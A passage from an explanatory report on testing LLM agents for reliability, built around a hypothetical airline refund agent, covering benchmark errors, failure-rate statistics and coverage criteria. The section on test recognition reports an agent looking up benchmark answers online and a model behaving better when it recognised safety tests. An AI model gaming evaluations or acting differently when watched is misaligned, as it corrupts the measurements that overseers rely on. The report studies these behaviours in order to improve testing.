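Developers can still trace an agent's policy rule to a test case, and the test case to a recorded trajectory. They also need to check that the rule applied at some point in the trajectory, because running the test doesn't guarantee that it did. For example, a test of the 500-dollar limit provides no evidence about the limit if the simulated customer gives up before asking for the money.

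*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) turns this check into a measurement. It studies agent skills, which are files of instructions that a harness gives a model for a certain kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. An LLM read each skill and proposed constraints of the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do that", each with a pointer to the passage it came from. People then removed, merged, split or corrected the proposals, leaving 4,283 constraints from 202 skills.

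A second LLM, the judge, compared the constraints with each trajectory. If a constraint's condition never arose, the judge marked the constraint as not covered. Otherwise, it marked the constraint as a pass or a fail, depending on what the agent did. The agent's claim that it had followed an instruction didn't count without evidence such as a tool call or a changed file.

To check the judge's reliability, two people independently labelled 359 samples. They agreed with each other in 98% of cases on whether the constraint was covered, and the judge agreed with their labels in 89%. When pass and fail were counted separately, agreement fell to 96% between the two people and 82% between the judge and their labels. All the samples came from the best-performing of the five agents, so the judge may be less accurate on the others.

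The five agents' runs on 87 benchmark tasks covered on average only 39% to 46% of the constraints. Successful runs covered more than unsuccessful ones, but still missed roughly 40% to 50%. The agents also broke many of the instructions that did apply, following 73% of them in successful runs and 70% in failed ones, so completing a task is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules. Some of the apparent violations are surely the judge's mistakes, but its 18% error rate probably doesn't explain them all.

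Tan and colleagues also rewrote the skills to emphasise instructions the agents had broken, without adding new information. On average, 16% of attempts at previously failed tasks then succeeded, with rates from 7% for the weakest agent to 31% for the strongest. The average includes tasks that would have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the benefit of the new wording is smaller by an unknown amount.

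An airline could apply the method to its whole policy and write tests for the uncovered rules. For refunds, it should compare each payment with the booking record using a short script rather than an LLM judge, which might misread the record.

### Tracing actions back to requests

Upward tracing can also still work if it starts from the agent's actions instead of its weights. A trajectory contains a finite list of tool calls, and a reviewer can ask which request and which rule justified each one.

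*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 test tasks built around changes nobody asked for. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11 o'clock, and the agent might also send new invitations to people outside the company. In another, the user asks it to forward "Alice's" email, but Alice has sent two with the same subject, and the agent might pick one without asking. A test that checks only whether the meeting moved or an email went out would miss both mistakes.

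The work is manageable because most steps don't change anything. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 14% to 18% of steps on τ-bench changed the database. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. The gap is partly due to τ-bench's scoring, which depends mainly on the final state of the database. At the airline, lookups need tracing as well, because the lookup tool also has a high grade.

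*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example of what such a review can find. An agent paid a τ-bench customer 200 dollars for a delay when the policy allowed 100. The policy pays 50 dollars per passenger for a delay and 100 for a cancellation, so if two people were travelling, the agent may have applied the cancellation rate.

### When the tests contradict the policy

Testers can make the same kind of mistake as agents. Cuadron and colleagues compared the official answers to τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with the airline policy and listed corrections to 24 of them. In five tasks, the official answer cancelled a booking before the agent had established that it should. Five others accepted only one of several correct solutions, for example by requiring one order for changes that the agent could make in any order. Two gave compensation for a delay to customers who weren't changing or cancelling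 their booking, including the gold member with the 50-dollar certificate. An agent that followed the policy in these cases would fail the test.

The corrections had a large effect on the scores, which are averages of three runs.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

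GPT-5 moved from last place to first without any change to the model, because the researchers corrected wrong answers in the benchmark and clarified vague instructions to the simulated customers. In 31 of the 50 tasks, the instructions had left out details such as which of two credit cards to use.

Upward tracing would have caught many of these errors with little effort, because it requires a test's author to name the clause that permits each action in the official answer. An author looking for a clause to justify the 50-dollar certificate would have noticed the condition about changing or cancelling.

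Corrections to tests need to be traced to requirements too. In one *τ-bench* task, a customer claims that someone on the phone has already approved a cancellation. Cuadron and colleagues changed the expected answer from not cancelling the booking to cancelling it. This correction looks doubtful because the cancellation rules contain no exception for approval by phone. An agent that accepts such claims would also be easy to cheat.

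According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton group now bases its main results on the 26 airline tasks without known problems. In March 2026, almost two years after the benchmark's original release, Sierra included fixes from Amazon's audit and other outside contributors in *τ³-Bench*.

### A trace table for refunds

The airline can build its own trace table before it trusts any score. Suppose it writes 11 test conversations and runs each one 20 times against a simulated booking system. T1 to T8 cover the eight combinations of the three refund conditions for a 310-dollar fare, and only T1 to T3 permit a refund. T9 and T10 involve valid refunds of 500 and 501 dollars. In T11, the airline cancels the flight home after a customer has flown out on a 620-dollar return ticket. The results below are invented.

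| Policy rule | What implements it | Tests | Runs where it applied | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: verify identity before any refund | One-time code and gate | T1–T8 | 71 of 160 | 0 |
| R2: refund only if the fare is refundable or the airline cancelled the flight | Gate | T1–T8 | 71 of 160 | 0 |
| R3: send refunds above 500 dollars to a person | Gate for the limit, prompt for the handover | T9, T10 | 20 of 40 | 1 |
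| R4: refund a customer who qualifies and asks | Prompt | T1–T3 | 60 of 60 | 2 |
| No rule: how much to refund | The model, up to 500 dollars | T11 | 20 of 20 | Nobody can tell |

R1 and R2 applied only when the model called the refund tool. It did so in 58 runs where a refund was due and 13 where it wasn't, and the gate blocked all 13. Since the gate had to block so few calls, the airline should also test it directly on all eight combinations. In the run that broke R3, the gate stopped the payment, but the agent never transferred the customer to a person.

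R4 wasn't in the original policy. The airline had written that the agent may issue a refund *only if* certain conditions hold, which forbids wrong refunds but doesn't require correct ones. An agent that refused every refund request would have complied. A tester discovered the omission when trying to link the expected result of T1, a paid refund, to a rule and finding none.

T11 exposes an ambiguity in the phrase "airline cancelled the flight", which assumes that a booking contains one flight. The customer might be owed 310 dollars for the flight home or 620 for the whole trip, and the tester can't write down the expected result without choosing between them. The agent requested 310 dollars in 13 runs and 620 in the other seven. More runs wouldn't show which amount is right, so whoever owns the refund policy has to decide.

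The last row also shows that the gate doesn't check whether the refund amount is correct. It checks only that the customer is entitled to a refund and that the amount is within the limit, so a customer owed 60 dollars could receive 500. If that happened 500 times in a day, the airline would lose 220,000 dollars, which puts the model's part of the refund function back in the high grade. To lower the grade again, the airline has to add a rule for the amount and have the gate calculate the amount from the booking record.

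## Testing when the same input can give different results

In the airline's trace table, the agent broke rule R4 in two of 60 runs by failing to refund customers who were owed money. In an ordinary program, a tester would have the faulty line repaired and rerun the test, but an agent would probably pass the rerun even if nothing had changed. One pass shows only that the agent can get the case right. The airline wants to know how often it does, so testers have to estimate that probability from many runs, treating each as one observation.

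### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose the agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, and no run influences another. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A long clean series is therefore unlikely if p is large. Testers decide how much risk of a lucky pass they will accept, usually 5%, and call it α. They then find the number of runs at which an unacceptable agent would have only that chance of passing:

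(1 − p)^n = α, so n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that violations are rarer than 1 in 1,000 runs, testers need 2,995 runs without a violation (ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up). For a small violation rate p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation.

The formula also shows that a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, because an agent with that rate would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

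Testers call this "95% confidence", meaning that an agent that breaks the rule once in 1,000 runs would pass such a campaign only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent is 95% likely to be good enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an assessor already believes and gives the probability of future success directly. For an assessor with no prior opinion, a system that has run without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 2,995 clean conversations, the airline could give even odds on another 2,995, about seven hours of its traffic.

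A test plan that allows no violations can also fail good agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 1 in 5,000, one fifth of the limit, still has a 45% chance of producing at least one violation in 2,995 runs. Testers can allow a few violations if they do more runs and set the number of allowed violations beforehand. Passing any of the plans below shows, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000.

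| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 1-in-5,000 agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 87% |

### One failure in a billion hours

The same arithmetic is why aviation authorities don't approve software based on long test runs. To show that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure.

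Running many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten testing enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the expected wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is more than a million years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000.

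The requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

One way engineers have tried to avoid such long tests is to extrapolate from debugging. As programmers remove faults, the program runs longer between failures, and a statistical model can project the trend. But programmers first find the faults that show up often, so each later repair takes longer and improves the program less. After 40 failures in one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. The models also usually depend on repairs adding no new faults. That is doubtful for code and more doubtful for a prompt,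 where a new sentence about refunds may change how the agent handles seats.

Redundancy lets engineers calculate a very low failure rate without having to observe it, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a program that fails once in a million executions, and the system goes with the majority. At least two programs would have to fail together, which would happen about three times in a trillion executions if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that undermined this assumption. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Copies of an LLM agent should be even less independent, and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for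 AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. The airline therefore can't have three copies of its agent vote and calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying theirs.

The limit comes from judging a complex system by its behaviour alone, so it applies to ordinary software too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C offers no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, because its writers didn't trust the results. But IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, though it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

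Looking back on their 1993 work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever proposed a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although people often quote the work that way. What testers can show depends on the system, the claim and the budget, and faster computers have made much longer simulated tests affordable. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. The airline is fairly well placed because it can simulate conversations cheaply and doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion, though somebody still has to judge the results.

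### One success or eight in a row

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed on the same task, so evaluators also report results over repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds. Pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. If each run has an independent 90% chance of success, pass@8 is nearly 100%, while pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%.

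Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing code that can be tested, but an agent handling a customer's refund request gets only one attempt. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a newsletter article, reports that the best agents in τ-bench's original retail tests solved fewer than half the tasks in a single run, and fewer than a quarter in every one of eight runs.

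The gap between the two measures helps a tester find out what is wrong. Suppose one agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance on every task. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 90% for the first and 43% for the second. The airline could send the kind of task the first agent always fails to a person and use the agent for everything else. It can't do that with the second agent, because it can't tell in advance which conversations will go wrong.

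### Measuring four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure such differences. The paper surveys practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and other safety-critical fields, identifies four recurring concerns, and defines twelve metrics for them, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
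|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | Average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether faults, new data formats or rewording hurt the agent | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
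| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 minus (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money. The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an average would hide catastrophic behavior that occurs only 1% of the time.

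Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after an audit by Cuadron and colleagues. Their protocol called for five runs per task, at temperature zero wherever the model supported it. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. An LLM judge checked for broken rules.

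Most of the agents handled failed tool calls and changed formats well. Rewording the requests caused more trouble, but how much depended on the task. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, probably because a reworded request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls. On GAIA, where a slightly different reading can start a completely different web search, several models did much worse.

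Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. However, an agent that succeeds on about 80% of all tasks could achieve that by stating 80% every time, which wouldn't help anyone decide which conversations to check. Agents have become better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they get right on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA.

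Consistency has improved least. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common rule violations on the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds.

The main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from the scales. Even the weakest agent scores 0.92 for robustness because it loses little of its already low accuracy, which leaves the overall score less room to rise. Predictability has more room to rise and ranges from 0.43 to 0.84.

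Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the corresponding pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give results for individual models, which show how thin some of the evidence is.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.329 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.728 | 95% |
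| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.890 | 94% |

Claude 3 Haiku gets a respectable consistency score mainly because it fails the same tasks every time. The three models' consistency scores are also closer than they look. The scores fit three runs per task rather than the planned five, since 79.5% is 62 runs out of 78, and 78 is three runs of 26 tasks. If each task was run three times, Claude 3 Haiku's runs agreed with each other on 19 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2's on 20 and GPT-5.5's on 21. These differences are too small to show whether consistency has improved. The gains in accuracy and calibration are much too large to dismiss for the same reason.

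The consistency formula also overstates agents' consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2. The formula in the first preprint had the opposite fault and gave 0 to every task on which any runs disagreed. The group corrected it after outside readers noticed.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in only one harness per benchmark. The LLM judge makes mistakes, and other researchers could reasonably choose other metrics. Running at temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, which the airline has to consider.

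### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

One objection is that separate reliability scores will become redundant as models become more capable. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time and be right. On this view, developers should simply make models more capable.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection for agents with perfect accuracy, but argue that agents are far from it and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder as models improve. As long as that is true, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the two 90% agents above. But the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time on every task, its outcome consistency can't be much below 0.96, so the score adds little.

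Even perfect accuracy would not be enough for the airline, because an agent can complete a task and still break a rule. For example, it may skip the identity check for a caller who is the real account holder, and a thief can exploit the same gap. The airline also has to test reworded requests, because a high score on the original requests doesn't establish that the agent can handle other wordings.

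Evidence on the newest models is sparse. In late November 2026, Princeton still listed the same 15 agents and described GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in its notes as no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, continually runs the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. On 20 November its top score was 80%, for the year-old GPT-5.1. OpenRouter mainly uses the benchmark to compare providers of the same model, since performance can differ between them. An airline should therefore test through the provider it will use in service.

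### Whether the runs are independent

The sample sizes above all assume independent runs, and testers can easily violate this assumption without noticing. Suppose the airline writes 150 conversations, runs each one 20 times, and sees no violations. If the 3,000 outcomes are independent, they show a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the wording of a conversation determines whether the agent breaks the rule, repeating the conversation adds no information. The airline then has only 150 independent observations, which show a violation rate below about 1 in 50.

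Repeating a conversation usually adds some information about the failure rate, but less than running a new one. The share of conversations with mixed results gives a rough idea of how much repeats add. Running 3,000 different conversations once each is the safest way to estimate a failure rate. Repeats are useful for checking whether the agent treats identical cases alike.

Runs can also share a cause of failure. If one model plays all the customers, it may never simulate an angry one. If the harness saves notes from one run and uses them in the next, an early mistake can spread to later runs. The vendor may also change the model halfway through the campaign, so the earlier results no longer describe the current agent.

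Testers create a subtler dependence when they repeat a test campaign until it passes. An agent that violates a rule once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-run test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. If the airline edits the prompt after a violation, the count has to restart from zero, preferably with new conversations, because the new prompt may work on the old ones but few others.

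### Whether the tests resemble the work

A failure rate also depends on the operating profile, the mix of inputs and conditions the agent will encounter in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. They add that nobody knows how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

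The airline's numbers could be badly wrong for this reason. Suppose the agent makes a false promise in 1 of 10,000 routine conversations, but in 1 of 50 about a cancelled flight. On a normal day, 4% of the 10,000 conversations are about cancellations, so the airline should expect about nine false promises. If only 1% of its test conversations are about cancellations, it will predict about three. If a storm grounds flights and 40% of the 10,000 conversations are about cancellations, it should expect about 81, even though the agent and its failure rate on each kind of conversation haven't changed.

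Writing a profile for a general-purpose agent may be impossible. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it, so there is no fixed mix over which to average a failure rate. They therefore present their scores as ways to compare agents, not as measures of the probability of failure in service. Pan and colleagues are stricter, saying that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, which may expire when the model, prompt or tools change.

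The airline's agent is much easier to test because it has three tools and there is a year of recorded conversations to sample from. Those conversations may have been with human agents, however, and customers may write differently to a machine. Some customers will also try to cheat the agent by looking for wording that works, and they will tell others when they find it. A sample of past conversations can't show how often they would succeed. The airline needs to test against deliberate attacks separately, and it shouldn't turn the results into a daily failure rate.

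### When a model recognises a test

Even tests that cover the right subjects in the right proportions can differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. For example, every customer may be called John Smith, every booking may have been made on the same day, and the simulated customers may write unusually tidy sentences. These clues can affect what models do because their training text includes benchmarks and discussions of AI testing. If an agent follows the rules more carefully in what looks like a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

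A Princeton group found such clues in its own GAIA setup. The harness gave the agent the full path of each attached file, which contained the benchmark's name. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. The answers were also in a folder the agent could open. The group removed the name from the paths, deleted the answers from the folder, and blocked the common sites that hosted them.

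Looking up answers inflates accuracy, and recognising a test could distort measurements of safety. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. This is limited evidence from one model, but it makes a spotless record in artificial scenarios less reassuring. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks doesn't prove that it was unaware of the test.

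The airline can reduce the problem by building its tests from real conversations, with names and booking codes replaced by realistic ones. It can also let the agent draft replies in live conversations that human staff are handling, without sending the replies or making any tool calls that change a booking. If the drafts contain more false promises than the simulated runs did, the simulation is too easy or too recognisable.

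### A test campaign for the airline

The airline can now decide how much testing each possible failure needs. Testing for wrong refunds doesn't require statistics, because the gate controls every refund and its amount. Testers can call the gate directly and need to run each case only once: all eight combinations of the three conditions, amounts of 500 and 501 dollars, and a booking database that doesn't respond.

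Next, the testers keep the 11 conversations from the trace table, with 20 runs of each, and add five rewordings of each conversation. They use these tests for diagnosis. If a conversation gives mixed results, or if the result changes with the wording, they reread the policy rule and then the prompt. They make all their edits at this stage and then freeze the agent.

The main sample tests replies, which have no gate. Suppose the airline will accept fewer than one false promise in 1,000 conversations, which would cost it at most 300 dollars a day at the cost per promise assumed in the grading. To show that the agent meets this limit, while allowing up to two false promises in the sample, the airline needs to test about 6,300 different conversations, chosen at random from the past year.

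Nobody wants to read every reply, so an LLM judge flags suspicious ones and people read those. Suppose a comparison with human readers shows that the judge catches four out of five false promises. The airline then has to show that false promises the judge can catch occur in fewer than 1 in 1,250 replies, which raises the required sample to about 7,900.

The same conversations provide evidence about the other tools. If 15% of customers want to change seats, the sample contains about 1,185 seat changes, and a script can compare each one with the request in the test case. Even if five were wrong, the airline could conclude that fewer than 1 in 100 seat changes go wrong. If another 5% of customers ask for refunds and 60% of those are owed one, the sample also contains about 237 valid refund requests. The earlier two failures in 60 runs were consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%,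 and those runs came from only three conversations. Eight failures among 237 different customers would lower that limit to about 6%. At 8 dollars per phone call, the airline can afford that failure rate.

A random sample contains few conversations from days with mass cancellations, so the airline should add about 630 of them. If the judge detects at most two false promises in these conversations, then with the same allowance for those it misses, the true rate on such days is below about 1 in 80. That could still mean up to 50 false promises among 4,000 customers with cancelled flights, so the airline may prefer to have the harness send a fixed, approved text about compensation on those days.

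Testing can't show that the lookup tool leaks rarely enough. One leak of a passenger's travel plans can do irreversible harm, so the airline might want to show that leaks happen less than once a year. At 10,000 conversations a day, that takes about 11 million test runs without a leak, or three years of traffic. A computer could perhaps simulate that many, but the airline doesn't have 11 million different and realistic conversations to test with, so it has to rely on the lookup tool's gate to prevent leaks.

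## Measuring how much of the agent the tests have exercised

A test campaign can include thousands of conversations and still leave some of the harness's code unexecuted. If no test conversation reaches the step limit, for example, nobody knows whether the code that enforces it works. Engineers who build certified software look for such gaps by measuring structural coverage, the share of a system's structure that the tests have exercised.

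### Finding code that no requirement called for

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for NASA, explains the procedure for DO-178B. DO-178C kept the same main criteria. Once every requirement has a test, testers run all the tests while a tool records which code executes.

Someone has to explain any code the tests didn't run. Perhaps the testers forgot a case, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. In the airline's gate, the tool would list the stray line that approves every refund for gold members.

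A test based on that line would confirm that gold members get paid, so Hayhurst and colleagues insist that testers write any extra tests from the requirements too. Coverage also can't reveal missing code, such as a 500-dollar limit that nobody programmed, so finding it still requires traceability.

### Four tests for the refund decision

DO-178C has three main coverage criteria, and stricter ones apply at higher levels. The airline's refund decision shows how they differ. The gate should pay when A AND (B OR C) is true, where A means the customer has proved their identity, B means the fare is refundable and C means the airline cancelled the flight. Suppose the code starts with the answer "refuse" and changes it to "pay" if the decision is true.

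| Criterion | What the tests have to do | Required at levels | Fewest tests here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement | A, B, C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B | 2 |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | A | 4 |
| All combinations | Try every combination of conditions | None | 8 |

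One refund request that meets all three conditions executes every statement, and adding one that meets none completes decision coverage. But a gate that didn't check identity would pass both tests, because it would still pay the first customer and refuse the second.

MC/DC, or modified condition/decision coverage, prevents this. For each condition, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. These four tests are enough:

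| Test | A: identity verified | B: fare refundable | C: airline cancelled | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Pay |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Pay |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Refuse |

Tests 2 and 4 isolate A, since only identity differs between them. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 2 and 3 isolate C.

A tester can check how useful these tests are by deliberately putting faults into the gate. The mutation score is the share of these faults that the tests detect. Six plausible faults are leaving out each of the three conditions in turn, writing AND for OR, writing OR for AND, and forgetting the brackets. The two tests for decision coverage detect none of the six, and the four tests in the table detect them all.

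Even a test set with complete MC/DC can miss a fault, depending on which tests are chosen. Test 4 could instead have been an unverified customer with a refundable fare on a flight that the airline didn't cancel. Tests 1 and 4 would then isolate A, so the set would still have complete MC/DC, but all four tests would pass even if the gate's brackets were forgotten. Most programming languages apply AND before OR, so without brackets the gate pays anyone whose flight the airline cancelled, verified or not.

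The airline's tests avoid this problem by running all eight combinations, but that is impossible for larger decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in the software of five Level A avionics units in 1995, about four in five of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had at least 36. Trying every combination of 36 inputs takes about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC may need only 37 tests.

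### Why a trained network has nothing to cover

The program that runs a dense neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and it performs nearly the same operations on every input, with different numbers. One question about baggage can execute practically all of the program's statements, and so can a conversation that ends in a false promise. A report of 100% statement coverage for the model would therefore be accurate but useless for judging how much of its behavior the tests have exercised.

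Some large models split their layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Tests could in principle leave an expert unused. But no requirement corresponds to an expert, so the tester wouldn't know what conversation to add or what the right answer would be.

Researchers have looked for something inside a network to count in place of lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons, each of which computes one number from the outputs of the previous layer. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. This measure at least varied with the tests. In three small networks, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons.

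More demanding versions followed. One divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. A third imitates MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes it as measuring whether a change of sign in one neuron affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that computes these measures and tried it on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network used in autonomous systems (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

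Researchers had doubts about coverage early on. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only after coverage had reached 100%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title.

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* by Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), who took 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly and made two kinds of altered copies. Some had a small change, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the model's answer the same. Others had a similarly small change, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", that made the answer wrong. If coverage were a good guide to faults, adding the second kind should have raised it much more than adding the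 first.

The harmful changes raised coverage barely more than the harmless ones. In decoder-only models, the type behind most current LLMs, one of the more sensitive measures rose by 22.1 percentage points with the harmful changes and 21.6 with the harmless ones. Across all measures and model types, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Coverage rose almost entirely because the inputs were new, whether or not the model got them wrong. At the lowest threshold, the correctly classified inputs had already activated every neuron in one model, so coverage could not rise any further.

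The measures did better as a check on variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage rose as the inputs became more spread out. But a tester can usually check variety with less work by looking at the inputs. The largest model with detailed results in the study has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents, and the calculation would take more computing power on larger models.

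Work since 2025 has partly revived the idea by no longer measuring coverage of individual neurons. *RACC* (2026) measures coverage along directions in a model's internal state that correspond to safety concepts, which takes less computation and connects the measure to what the tester cares about. Vendors may find it useful in safety testing, but it doesn't supply the missing requirements for a model's parts, and an airline that rents its model can't see the internal state.

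Other methods measure how much of the agent's instructions the tests exercise. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) emphasises a requirement in the prompt, then estimates whether a test covers it from how predictable the test is to an LLM. Tan and colleagues' *Skill Coverage* uses recorded runs for a similar purpose. Both avoid the problem with neuron coverage, because a tester can read an uncovered instruction and write a test for it.

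### Replacing the model with fixed replies

Structural coverage works on the harness as it does on other code, but parts of the harness run only when the model produces a particular kind of output. A tester may wait a long time for that output.

The airline's gate has this problem. In the trace table, it had to block only 13 refund calls, and all 13 could have come from verified customers with non-refundable fares. If so, the gate never had to refuse anyone for lack of identification, and the runs didn't achieve MC/DC on it. These conversations test the gate less as the model gets better at following the policy, because it makes fewer calls that the gate has to block.

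Testers can get around this by temporarily replacing the model with a small program that returns prewritten replies. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. Their method also records a trace of each run and automatically compares it with the expected tool calls.

One test involves an agent that helps drivers with their cars. Fixed replies lead the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle check until the driver asks for winter tyres. The real model then takes over, and the test passes only if the trace shows that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked the right one. Testers can translate the driver's message into German or Chinese and keep the same pass condition, because the correct tool calls don't depend on the language.

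Kohl and colleagues show results for one part of the agent's code, where the tests reached 96% coverage, counting statements and branches together. A branch is one of the paths the code can take at a decision. This part of the code has only 136 statements, so the figure doesn't show how well the method would work on a large harness. The engineers found that tests became faster and failures easier to trace, but they acknowledge this evidence is qualitative.

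Fixed replies also let the airline test outputs that its model rarely or never produces. A tester can write a refund call with no amount, an amount of minus 310 dollars, or a booking code that doesn't exist. Another reply could contain two refund calls for the same booking. If the gate checks both before the booking record changes, each call satisfies the refund rule and the airline refunds the customer twice. The airline's policy has no rule against this, so the test exposes a missing requirement as well as a possible fault.

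These tests show what the harness does with a given output, but not how often the model produces that output, so they don't replace tests with the real model.

### How thoroughly developers test their harnesses

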